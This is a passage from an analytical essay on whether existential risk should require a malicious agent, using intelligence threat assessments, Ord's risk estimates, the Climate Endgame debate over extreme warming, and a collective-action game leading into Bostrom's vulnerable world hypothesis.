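American intelligence agencies don't apply it literally either. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) begins its *Annual Threat Assessment* by promising early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities", and most of the document is about hostile states, terrorists and criminals. But it also warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to pathogens being released unintentionally, that Ebola and mpox could spread beyond the regions where they are endemic, and that engineers need to limit the risks of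 AI systems acting autonomously.

Drug traffickers are among the agencies' top concerns. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025, according to the assessment, but the cartels sell them for money and gain nothing when a customer dies. They would meet the knowledge clause but not the malice clause. The assessment even describes the war in Ukraine as something that could expand into an "existential threat" to the United States. Nobody need intend that outcome, since the war, according to the assessment, raises the risk of inadvertent as well as deliberate escalation.

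### Why climate change left the list

The 2026 assessment omits climate change, as the previous year's did. This could be read as evidence that security professionals count something as a threat only if an enemy is behind it.

*Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (Axios, 2025) reports that the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment omitted climate change for the first time in over a decade. Senator Angus King asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, why the subject was missing when all 11 previous reports had included it. Gabbard replied that the assessment focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats to our national security". She denied telling the agencies to avoid the subject.

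Her reply was about how direct and how serious a threat is, and neither requires an agent. An asteroid heading for Ohio, for example, would be a very direct threat. The 2026 edition adds a restriction by dealing mainly with threats over the next year, which would also exclude many slow dangers, whatever their source.

The earlier editions are better evidence. Sikorsky (2025), in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*, quotes the 2009 edition, in which the agencies conceded that climate change was "not traditionally viewed" as a threat to national security. They included it anyway because they expected it to affect Americans in major ways. So the tradition that Singer's formula represents is real, but the agencies had departed from it by 2009 and continued to do so during Donald Trump's first term.

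In *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, Sikorsky (2026) blames politics for the change. She reports that Gabbard gutted the office responsible for climate analysis, saying that it had pursued a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Sikorsky runs a centre devoted to climate and security, so she has a stake in the argument. But her explanation fits the dates better than a change in the meaning of "threat" would, because the agencies warned about the climate in 2019, even though it had no intentions then either.

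The 2026 edition also shows what an analyst can miss by leaving out a cause that has no intentions. It describes Russian and Chinese plans for Arctic shipping as the sea routes become more accessible but, as Sikorsky points out, never explains why access is improving.

### A tool needs someone to use it

In 2016, Torres gave a better reason to think about agents: "a tool without an agent isn't going to destroy the world". Torres complained that existential risk researchers had written a great deal about dangerous technologies but very little about who might use them.

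Torres uses two imaginary worlds to illustrate that danger depends on agents as well as on the technologies available to them. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but the inhabitants are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. World Y is more dangerous, despite having fewer of these technologies, because its inhabitants are far more likely to use the one they have.

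Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one, in order to identify which agents are dangerous. The candidates include people with a grudge against the world, radical environmentalists, and religious groups that expect an apocalypse. One model for the first group is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute, fitted a bulldozer with armour and demolished much of what his opponents had built. He was the only person who died, and some residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone. Someone who felt the same way about all of civilisation might want to ruin it permanently without wanting to kill people.

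The button also shows how narrow the malice clause is. A radical environmentalist might press it to save every other species. The deaths would then be a means to an end, like those caused by the general who bombs a city to stop a war, so the clause would exclude the deliberate extermination of humanity. It would also exclude a believer who pressed the button because he thought the world had to end before God could renew it. Covering these cases means weakening the clause to require only an agent that intends the catastrophe, for any reason.

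Even then, it would cover few known groups. Torres found no notable movement that had set out to kill everyone, including its own members. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected a third world war but believed its followers could survive it.

Torres thinks that agents can cause catastrophes through "terror", which is intended, or through "error", and suspects that far more people could cause one by mistake than would ever want to. In the peaceful world X, error is probably the main danger. One kind of catastrophe can also turn into the other. A state might try to defeat its enemies with nuclear missiles, misjudge the number, and cause a nuclear winter that also kills its own population.

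Accidents could add up to a serious risk even if nobody involved were malicious or unusually careless. Torres imagines hundreds of millions of hobbyists handling microbes at home. If there were 100 million, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of accidentally releasing something catastrophic, the chance of at least one such release would be about 10 per cent a year.

Torres's argument therefore supports at most the causal clause, and only for dangers that involve a tool. Torres puts asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are not tools, in a separate category of risks from nature. Climate change is in another, as a by-product of industry that worsens other dangers by causing shortages and conflict. The rule may not hold for all technology either. In an earlier essay, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016), Torres allowed that there were "perhaps" one or two exceptions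 but did not name them.

The argument is compatible with Torres's definition of existential risks by their consequences, since its purpose was to help researchers estimate and prevent catastrophes.

### Risk and danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger could support the causal clause more directly. In *Risk: A Sociological Theory*, first published in German in 1991, he argued that a possible loss is a risk if people attribute it to a decision and a danger if they attribute it to something outside.

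Getting wet in the rain, for example, is a danger to someone with no means of keeping dry, but a risk that an umbrella owner takes by leaving the umbrella at home. In this vocabulary, the asteroid is an existential danger, and only catastrophes that follow from decisions are existential risks. The decisions need not be malicious, so the laboratory leak and climate change still qualify.

This usage is coherent, and "taking a risk" does suggest a choice. But Luhmann was describing how people attribute losses, and they can attribute the same loss in more than one way. The owners of a chemical plant take a risk when they build it, while the families next door, who had no say, face a danger. Severe global warming would be a risk for the governments that allowed it and a danger for a child born in 2090. If the causal clause followed Luhmann, climate change would be an existential risk for some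 of its victims and not for others.

The classification could also change while the physical threat stayed the same. In 1900, nobody could have stopped an asteroid, so an impact would have been a danger rather than a risk. Once a government can build a spacecraft to deflect one, an impact becomes partly the result of its decision not to do so. The asteroid would thus become an existential risk when people acquired a defence against it, even though the defence made them safer.

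Luhmann's distinction separates people who can still decide from people who can only be affected, and those two groups often disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The distinction is useful for understanding any catastrophe, but it doesn't help to decide which catastrophes are existential.

### Can anyone be deterred?

A more practical argument for a clause requiring an agent is that some remedies work only on agents. Governments can threaten, bargain with and punish agents, but they can't do this to a volcano. Deterrence in particular depends on what the other side believes, and a virus has no beliefs. *Deterrence and Perception* mentions the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation and probably helped to convince the Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

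Agents also respond to the defences against them. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, the two sides in Ukraine devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. It also expects that American efforts to protect satellites will push competitors to look for new weapons, so a defence can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. An asteroid doesn't change course when somebody builds an interceptor. People who plan defences therefore have good reasons to keep agents in a separate category.

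If the malice clause were meant to identify cases where threats and punishments work, it would leave out most of those cases and keep one of the least promising. Someone who wants everybody dead and places no value on his own life has nothing to fear from retaliation, though the police might still stop him by guarding the pathogens he needs. The owners of a coal plant and the director of a laboratory, whom the clause excludes, respond to taxes, inspections and the prospect of losing a licence.

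Bazilian and Hendrix, writing in Just Security in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that some dangers can't be deterred. They called pandemics and climate change "actorless threats", meaning threats with no discernible enemy, and argued that American strategy is designed to identify, deter or compel armed opponents. If North Korea had killed 200,000 Americans, the government would have used its arsenal and alliances to punish the attack and deter another, but its nuclear forces were no use against a virus that had killed as many. Bazilian and Hendrix still called the virus a threat, and wanted to change the strategy by bringing environmental and health agencies into security planning and redirecting military research.

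The term "actorless" can mislead, because it means that a threat has no instigator or enemy, not that people played no part in causing it. Bazilian, Goldthau and Westphal (2021), in *Actorless Threats*, say that these threats are man-made, but that the chain from cause to effect is longer and harder to trace than usual. Climate change as they describe it would easily satisfy the causal clause but fail the malice clause.

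In *COVID-19 and Climate Change Will Change the Definition of National Security*, Patrick shares the view that the biggest dangers are now "threats without a threatener", but he understands why traditional strategists resist it. In the 1990s, supporters of "human security" wanted "security" to include food, health, the environment and much else. Critics complained that this conflated military dangers with ordinary development problems. If anything bad is a security threat, the term no longer helps a government set priorities.

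Requiring an enemy is one way to stop the concept from expanding to include problems like unemployment and bad housing. The definition of existential risk doesn't need this requirement, because its threshold for severity is already very high. Recessions and ordinary droughts don't meet it, however many people they hurt. An asteroid impact does, because it could kill everyone.

### The cost of calling something a threat

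Other critics fear how governments will use the language of security. In *Climate Change and Global Security*, the law professor Craig Martin explains that they associate "securitisation", the treatment of a non-military problem as a security issue, with secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. They also think it makes climate change harder to solve, because a government that sees warming as a matter of national security may concentrate on protecting its own territory from the effects, and on the threat from other states, when it should be cooperating with those states to reduce emissions.

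If alarming terms such as "existential risk" lead governments to look for enemies, it might be safer to reserve those terms for dangers that involve an enemy. Governments would then be less likely to use soldiers to deal with dangers such as extreme weather.

Martin himself doesn't draw this conclusion. He thinks the language of security is useful for showing how urgent climate change is, provided that it refers to the security of humanity as a whole and not of one state. In his account, a security policy has to specify what it protects, which values are at stake and what threatens them, but it need not specify an enemy. Bazilian and Hendrix likewise insist that treating climate change as a security issue is different from handing it to the military.

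The critics may be right that governments can't be trusted to observe this difference. If so, officials should be careful about declaring emergencies. But whether a danger could end humanity doesn't depend on how badly a government might react to hearing about it, so the definition of existential risk shouldn't depend on that either.

### What each clause would remove

The numbers in Ord's *The Precipice* show how much the choice between the clauses matters. In 2020, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several sources over the following hundred years, dating slow catastrophes to their point of no return. These were his own judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

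| Source | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Malice clause | Knowledge clause | Causal clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| "Naturally" arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Removed | Removed | Partly kept |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Removed | Mostly kept | Kept |
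| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Removed | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Removed | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Removed, if the AI is indifferent | Depends on the AI | Kept |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Kept |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept |

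Ord estimated the total risk at about 1 in 6. The verdicts in the last three columns are not his, and several are debatable. He put "naturally" in quotation marks because farming and travel affect how diseases emerge and spread, so part of the risk in that row might still count under the causal clause.

The causal clause barely changes the total. The three sources it removes entirely add up to about 1 in 10,000, so the remaining risk is still about 1 in 6.

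The malice clause removes most of Ord's total. Suppose half the risk from engineered pandemics came from people who wanted humanity to end, which is probably generous, and the same were true of each of the last two lines. The total would fall to about 1 in 23. Without those two lines, it would be 1 in 60, a tenth of Ord's figure.

Unaligned AI is the largest single risk on the list, at 1 in 10. Under the knowledge clause, whether it stays on the list depends on whether a machine can know that it is harming people. If a machine can't, more than half of the total risk may disappear because of an answer in the philosophy of mind, even though the machine would be just as dangerous either way.

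In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Neither change affects the last three columns, because the clauses depend on a risk's source, not its size.

A defender of the malice clause could accept all this and say that the risks the clause excludes are serious but need another name. Researchers would then have to study two groups of catastrophes that destroy the same future, and to compare them they would need a third term covering both, as "existential risk" already does.

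The arguments for requiring an agent also support different versions of the requirement. Singer's formula favours hostile intent, Torres and Luhmann support at most the presence of some agent, and the argument from deterrence favours agents who respond to incentives. All of these arguments help people estimate a risk or decide what to do about it. They are good reasons to sort existential risks by cause, as Torres does, but they give no reason to change the definition.

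Sorting risks by cause also requires a definition that includes every cause. A main claim of *The Precipice* is that humanity now faces far more risk from its own actions than from nature, more than a thousand times as much on Ord's figures. If the definition required an agent, the existential risk from nature would be zero whatever astronomers and geologists discovered, and Ord could not have made the comparison.

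## Climate change as an existential risk

Someone might deny that climate change is an existential risk on the grounds that it is the wrong kind of danger, since nobody is trying to bring it about. Someone else might accept that it could in principle ruin humanity's future, but think it too mild or too unlikely to do so. A definition of existential risk can settle the first objection but not the second, which depends on temperatures, harvests and how governments behave in a crisis.

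### The right kind of danger

In 2002, Bostrom listed moderate global warming as an example of a global but endurable risk, alongside major recessions and threats to the planet's biodiversity. He listed runaway warming, in which the release of greenhouse gases sets off a strongly self-reinforcing feedback, among the "bangs", or sudden extinctions. He suggested that this may have happened on Venus, where the atmosphere is thick with carbon dioxide and the temperature is about 450 °C. He hoped that people would find a technological remedy before the Earth went far in that direction.

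Bostrom distinguishes runaway warming from less severe climate change by how much damage each would do. The same cars and power stations would cause both, and their owners would have the same aims in either case. If the absence of an enemy ruled out climate change as an existential risk, it would rule out runaway warming too.

Some outcomes lie between them. Bostrom lists ecological destruction among the "crunches", in which people live on but can never develop further. He imagines a society that loses its technology in some other disaster, tries to rebuild, and finds that its ancestors have used up the easily reached coal and oil. Greaves's example, a permanent fall in the number of people the Earth can support, is another such case. If the value of the future is proportional to the population, a permanent fall in capacity from 10 billion people to 2 billion destroys 80 per cent of that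 value, which is enough for an existential catastrophe if the threshold is one half. A fall to 8 billion from the same cause destroys 20 per cent, which is not enough.

Some climate researchers want a wider definition. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) defines a risk as existential if it threatens the existence of a subject, which can be a person, a community, a state or all of humanity. The risk must threaten survival or basic human needs, and a loss of well-being is not usually enough. By this definition, rising seas are an existential risk to a low-lying island state. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used the word this way in its 2022 report on impacts. But Huggel and colleagues observe that none of the "key risks" in the panel's previous assessment would threaten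 human civilisation as a whole. Like Setiya's looser reading, their definition differs from Bostrom's on whose existence matters, but like Bostrom's, it does not specify what causes the risk.

### How hot could it get?

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. They expected the trajectory at the time to lead to warming of between 2.1 and 3.9 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, or about 2.1 °C if governments kept all their long-term pledges. They called anything above 3 °C by 2100 "extreme".

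The range is wide because both future greenhouse gas emissions and climate sensitivity are uncertain. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The same emissions would therefore cause 60 per cent more warming at the top of the likely range than at the bottom.

Feedbacks could add to the warming. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, while drought and fire in the Amazon release carbon stored in the forest. Some of these changes may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they become abrupt or irreversible, and passing one could make it easier to pass another. The climate could then keep warming for a while even after people cut their emissions. Kemp and colleagues accept that other feedbacks may dampen the warming.

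ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in his 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity made the hottest scenarios look less likely, but that much about the feedbacks remains uncertain.

### Runaway warming and heat

The most direct way climate change could cause extinction is through a runaway greenhouse. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so warming leads to more warming. In a full runaway, this continues until the oceans have evaporated. In a moist greenhouse, which is less extreme, the oceans last much longer, but the upper atmosphere becomes damp enough for water to escape slowly into space. Either would be fatal to humanity. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling of a moist greenhouse when they warn that poorly understood cloud feedbacks might cause sudden, irreversible warming, though they say such effects are largely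 speculative.

One of these cloud feedbacks involves stratocumulus, low, flat sheets of cloud that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In a simulation that Kemp and colleagues and ÓhÉigeartaigh discuss, the sheets break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and the planet warms by another 8 °C. At the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, that much carbon dioxide would already have caused about 6.6 °C of warming, so the total would be between 14 and 15 °C. The modellers stressed that the result was uncertain.

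The human body cools itself by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate. Scientists measure this with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. In 2010, the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, however fit they were. They estimated that some regions would start to pass this limit with about 7 °C of global warming, and that with 11 to 12 °C these regions would include the places where most people now live.

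Even then, a large minority of today's population would live outside those regions, and people inside them could shelter in cooled buildings while they had electricity. The power might fail, however, and Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys a power grid just before a deadly heatwave. Such heat could kill enormous numbers of people and force many others to move, but it would not by itself reach everyone. The cloud scenario is more frightening because its warming exceeds the levels that Sherwood and Huber considered.

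At lower levels of warming, the figures suggest hardship more than a limit to survival. About 30 million people live on the 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C. Kemp and colleagues project that around 2 billion could live in such heat by 2070 if emissions and population growth were both fairly high. This would be very hard on them, but people already live in these conditions. Kemp and colleagues also cite an IPCC finding that heat and humidity could expose 50 to 75 per cent of the world's population to life-threatening conditions by the end of the century. Many people exposed to such conditions would survive, especially those who can afford to stay indoors.

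### Food, conflict and disease

Crops may fail well before the heat exceeds what people can tolerate. Kemp and colleagues report that the chance of the four leading maize regions losing more than a tenth of their production in a given year is 7 per cent with 2 °C of warming and 86 per cent with 4 °C. Losing a tenth of the crop would raise prices, and people in poor countries would die, but it would not starve humanity, since farmers feed much of the world's maize to animals.

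The loss of other species could damage harvests too. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a literature survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who found growing scepticism that declining biodiversity threatens human existence. They thought civilisation would survive unless something extraordinary happened, such as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it implausible that environmental damage would directly cause human extinction, but thinks it could leave civilisation much less resilient.

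Most of the argument for an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what people do when things go wrong. A poor harvest makes people hungry, hunger contributes to conflict, and conflict drives farmers off their land, so the next harvest is smaller. Richards, Lupton and Allwood have mapped connections like these in a causal loop diagram. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and its signs show whether each effect changes in the same direction as its cause or the opposite one. According to Kemp and colleagues, the diagram draws on 41 studies and connects climate change and food insecurity with deaths, conflict and emigration, three contributors to the collapse of societies.

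A diagram of this kind can show that a loop reinforces itself, but not how strongly. Suppose each pass round the loop causes *g* times as much new harm as the pass before. If *g* is less than 1, the total harm is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original shock, which is twice the shock when *g* is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The diagram would have the same arrows in all these cases, though only the last resembles the collapse of a civilisation.

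There is little evidence about how strong these connections are. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship between climate and conflict complicated, and say only that climate change is possibly a risk factor, especially where ethnic groups are already in conflict. In a review they cite, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed the more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and war. Fairly small regional changes in climate have been linked to the fall of past societies, but those societies couldn't import grain from overseas. Modern trade protects people against a local drought, but it also lets a crisis in one country spread to others, as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did.

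A catastrophe that people survive is existential only if the damage is also permanent. Some physical changes are close to permanent. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2 °C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and a return to present-day temperatures does not restore its current shape. According to Huggel and colleagues, losing both that sheet and Greenland's would raise the sea by about 10 metres, although this would take centuries if not millennia. Many coastal cities would be lost, but people would have a long time to move and most of the world's land would stay dry.

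Climate change could also stop people recovering from another disaster. A farming society might cope with a hotter world until a nuclear war destroyed its trade and machines, and then be unable to grow enough food. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that is dormant in some conditions and active in others. Like Bostrom's case of the missing coal, it needs a separate disaster first.

### The argument over *Climate Endgame*

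Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme and gave no probability of extinction. They avoided the usual definition of existential risk, which they considered too ambiguous to build a science on. They defined "global catastrophic risk" as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption to systems such as food supply. Today that would mean about 2 billion deaths, by far the worst disaster in history. Roughly as many people would remain as were alive in 2000, so the disaster would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

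In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that extreme outcomes deserved study but already received plenty of attention. They objected in particular to the scenario behind the estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat, which assumes that the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. In the high-emissions scenario they found more plausible, warming by 2100 is very likely to be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C. Economists' projections of the damage in that year range from about 2 to 15 per cent of world income. Burgess and colleagues add that even in the most pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. If income doubled and was then reduced by 15 per cent, people would still be 70 per cent richer than before.

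These figures are a good reason to doubt that a collapse is the most likely outcome. They are less useful for estimating the chance of an unlikely one, because an average loss of income can hide a small chance of losing nearly everything. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues criticize the economic models on similar grounds. They agree that emissions as high as those in the coal-heavy scenario look unlikely, but point out that the climate could respond more strongly than expected or people could keep emitting after 2100.

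They also argue that a catastrophe could happen with less warming, because five layers of the problem could each go wrong: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, and the layers were independent, the chance that all five would avoid one would be 0.99 to the power 5, or about 95 per cent, leaving about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

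The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed 99 per cent. With 99.9 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause catastrophe. High emissions don't kill billions of people unless the climate responds, crops fail and governments cope badly. If all five layers had to fail, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the probability would be 1 in 10 billion.

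The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, and the layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues say. If the layers tend to fail together, the failures are concentrated in the same futures, so the chance that at least one fails goes down, to as little as 1 per cent, while the chance that all of them fail goes up, possibly also to 1 per cent. Both figures could be higher if trouble in one layer raises the overall chance of trouble in the others above 1 per cent. The example is a fair warning against looking only at temperature, but it is not an estimate of the risk, and the catastrophe in question need not be existential.

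The exchange was partly about the effects of alarming people. Burgess and colleagues recalled that exaggerated fears of overpopulation had contributed to forced sterilisations and abortions. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), they agreed with another critic that they could learn from older research on disasters, but said little of it considered human extinction.

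ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Thorstad's criticism that Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high. John Halstead, whose research the philosopher Will MacAskill drew on, wrote in 2022 that he struggled to get the direct risk of extinction from climate change above 1 in 100,000. His figure isn't directly comparable with Ord's, which includes catastrophes that people survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no figure of his own for climate change, but he reports that Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low. He regards total extinction as "a very high bar" even for several disasters at once.

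A risk of 1 in 100,000 is large enough to count as existential by the standard of Ord's own list, which includes asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000. A low probability is a reason to spend less money on a danger, but it can't be a reason to exclude climate change from a list that includes asteroids.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The routes through hunger and war have no single cause. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of disasters to describe dangers of this kind:

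Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the human system that the hazard strikes, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's position on a fault line. This formula multiplies its terms, as Singer's formula for threats does, but it does not include hostile intent.

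In a lethal heatwave, the hazard is the heat, the exposure is the number of people living in its path, and the vulnerability might be an unreliable power grid. If risk is literally the product of these three, halving any one of them would halve the risk, so it would be arbitrary to call the heat the cause of the deaths and treat the power grid as background.

The formula also suggests a weakness in arguments from past survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of humans and their ancestors to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's caution that the estimate does not account for how fragile modern civilisation is. A volcanic eruption that darkened the sky for three years might have been a smaller problem for scattered bands of hunters than for a city that imports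 all its food.

Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated too much on "existential hazards", which are powerful enough to destroy humanity more or less regardless of what people do. One example would be a physics experiment that altered the laws of nature nearby. They argue that such a hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. Something still has to set off the collapse, but a fairly small shock, or many small ones, could bring down a system that was already weak. They call such collapses "boring apocalypses".

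In their scheme, intention is one of several ways a vulnerability can arise. Some vulnerabilities are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from omission, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, in which they include the failure of institutions to work together on a known risk like climate change. A few are deliberate, though the people who choose them don't want the catastrophe. For example, nuclear states that keep missiles ready to launch on the warning of a fallible radar system accept some danger of accidental war to deter their enemies.

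Climate change fits the formula less neatly than an earthquake does. Liu and colleagues list extreme climate change as a form of exposure, caused indirectly by arrangements that people made for other purposes. A hospital manager preparing for next summer would more naturally call the heat a hazard. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the economy that suffers from the heat also helped to produce it. There is therefore no clear line between an external danger and an internal weakness. Someone looking for the one outside force behind a climate catastrophe would have to draw that line, and the answer would depend on where they drew it.

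People's responses can also add to the danger, and Kemp and colleagues include response as a fourth part of any risk. Governments short of food may ban exports and leave their neighbours hungry. Governments might also spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war then interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly. Spraying might therefore make the worst outcomes worse even if it improved the typical one.

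How far this supports the idea of a boring apocalypse depends on what "apocalypse" means. Liu and colleagues' historical evidence is about civilisations that collapsed. It makes another collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to rebuild, and it is no evidence that they would all die. The larger uncertainty is whether a collapse of today's interconnected civilisation would be different, since there might be no unaffected neighbours to help.

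### A risk or a risk factor?

Ord deals with these indirect routes by distinguishing existential risks from existential risk factors. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. He takes the idea from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer. One can measure a factor's contribution by comparing the current total existential risk with what it would be if the factor were as small as possible.

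Suppose, for illustration, that the total existential risk over the next century is 16 per cent, and that it would be 15 per cent if the climate stopped warming. Warming would then contribute one percentage point, which is ten times Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from climate change. So a danger can matter more as a risk factor than as a direct risk.

The other dangers that Ord discusses suggest that the lack of an agent is not the reason for labelling climate change a mere risk factor.

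| | Agents in conflict or intending harm | Nobody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk | An attack with an engineered pathogen | An asteroid impact |
| Risk factor | War between great powers | Climate change that destabilises governments |

Whether something is a risk factor or a direct risk does not depend on whether agents are involved. Ord's main example of a risk factor, war between great powers, involves agents who are trying to kill one another, while asteroids are direct risks and involve no agents. If a drought left a country so short of food that it invaded its neighbour, and the invasion led to a nuclear war, the drought would be a risk factor because the nuclear war would do the killing. If a hostile government had instead caused the shortage by burning the crops, the arson would be a risk factor for the same reason.

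Something is therefore a factor because of its place in the chain of causes. The distinction partly serves to prevent double counting. Deaths in a nuclear war that began with a drought belong under nuclear war on Ord's list, and counting them again under climate change would make the total too high. But someone deciding whether to cut emissions should care about all the deaths that the cuts would prevent, wherever they are listed. Kemp and colleagues make this easier by defining an "extinction threat" as any plausible and significant contributor to the risk of extinction, so climate change could qualify through wars and famines as well as through heat.

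It is also hard to say how direct a risk must be to count as direct. A large asteroid, too, would kill most of its victims through hunger, by filling the sky with dust and ruining harvests. One difference is that the dust follows from the impact by physics alone, whereas a drought leads to war only if somebody orders an attack. Leaders facing the same drought might share their grain instead. Agents therefore help explain why climate change looks like an indirect danger, but these agents are people whose choices could still prevent warming from leading to catastrophe.

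## Outcomes that many actors produce and none wants

Climate change is one example of a general pattern in which each actor does something sensible for its own ends, and together they produce an outcome that all of them would have given something up to avoid. A simple game shows how this can happen without malice or stupidity, and what would have to be added to make the outcome existential.

### A game with a hundred states

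Suppose 100 states can each use a new technology. A state that uses it gains 10 units of whatever states value, but each use makes every state, including the user, lose 1 unit. A state is therefore 9 units better off if it uses the technology than if it abstains, however many others use it.

So all 100 use it, and each ends up at 10 − 100 = −90. If nobody had used it, each would be at zero. The first state to use it gains while the others lose. With ten users, the users only break even, and with more than ten, every state is worse off than if the technology had never existed. Yet a state that stopped alone would fall from −90 to −99. Economists call such an outcome an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

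No state in the game wants to hurt another, and even slight concern for the others would prevent the outcome. The user gains 9 and the other 99 states lose 1 each, so any state that cared about the others' payoffs more than one-eleventh as much as its own would abstain.

This is a bad outcome but not an existential catastrophe, because the states could stop next year and recover. Suppose, though, that the technology also does irreparable damage that accumulates, and that it ruins every state's future for good once the number of users reaches a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 60, a state that expects exactly 59 others to use the technology has a strong reason to abstain. A state that expects all 99 others to use it has no such reason, because the future is lost either way and it can still gain its 9. It is therefore an equilibrium for exactly 59 states to use the technology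 and narrowly avoid ruin, and also for all 100 to use it and be ruined.

It is more realistic to assume that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number of users from 1 to 100, and that losing the future costs each state 800. Each extra user then raises the chance of ruin by one percentage point, which costs that user 8 on average. This is less than the 9 it gains, so the technology is still worth using. All 100 states use it, ruin is certain, and each ends at −890. Each state's decision gained it 1 on average and cost the other states a combined 891 on average.

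If 800 is most of what a state has to lose, this is an existential catastrophe under any standard definition that counts the loss of future value. But the result depends on how far ahead the leaders look. They would have abstained if they had valued their countries' futures at more than 900.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a similar case with individuals instead of states. Almost anyone can take some private action that saves them a fraction of their annual income, and if half the world's population takes it, the side effects devastate civilisation. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, judging by how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. If people became altruistic enough to forgo 2 per cent instead of 1, they would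 avoid only the further disasters in which the saving lies between those two figures.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

That case is part of a larger argument that Bostrom published in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

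The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
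2. States have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
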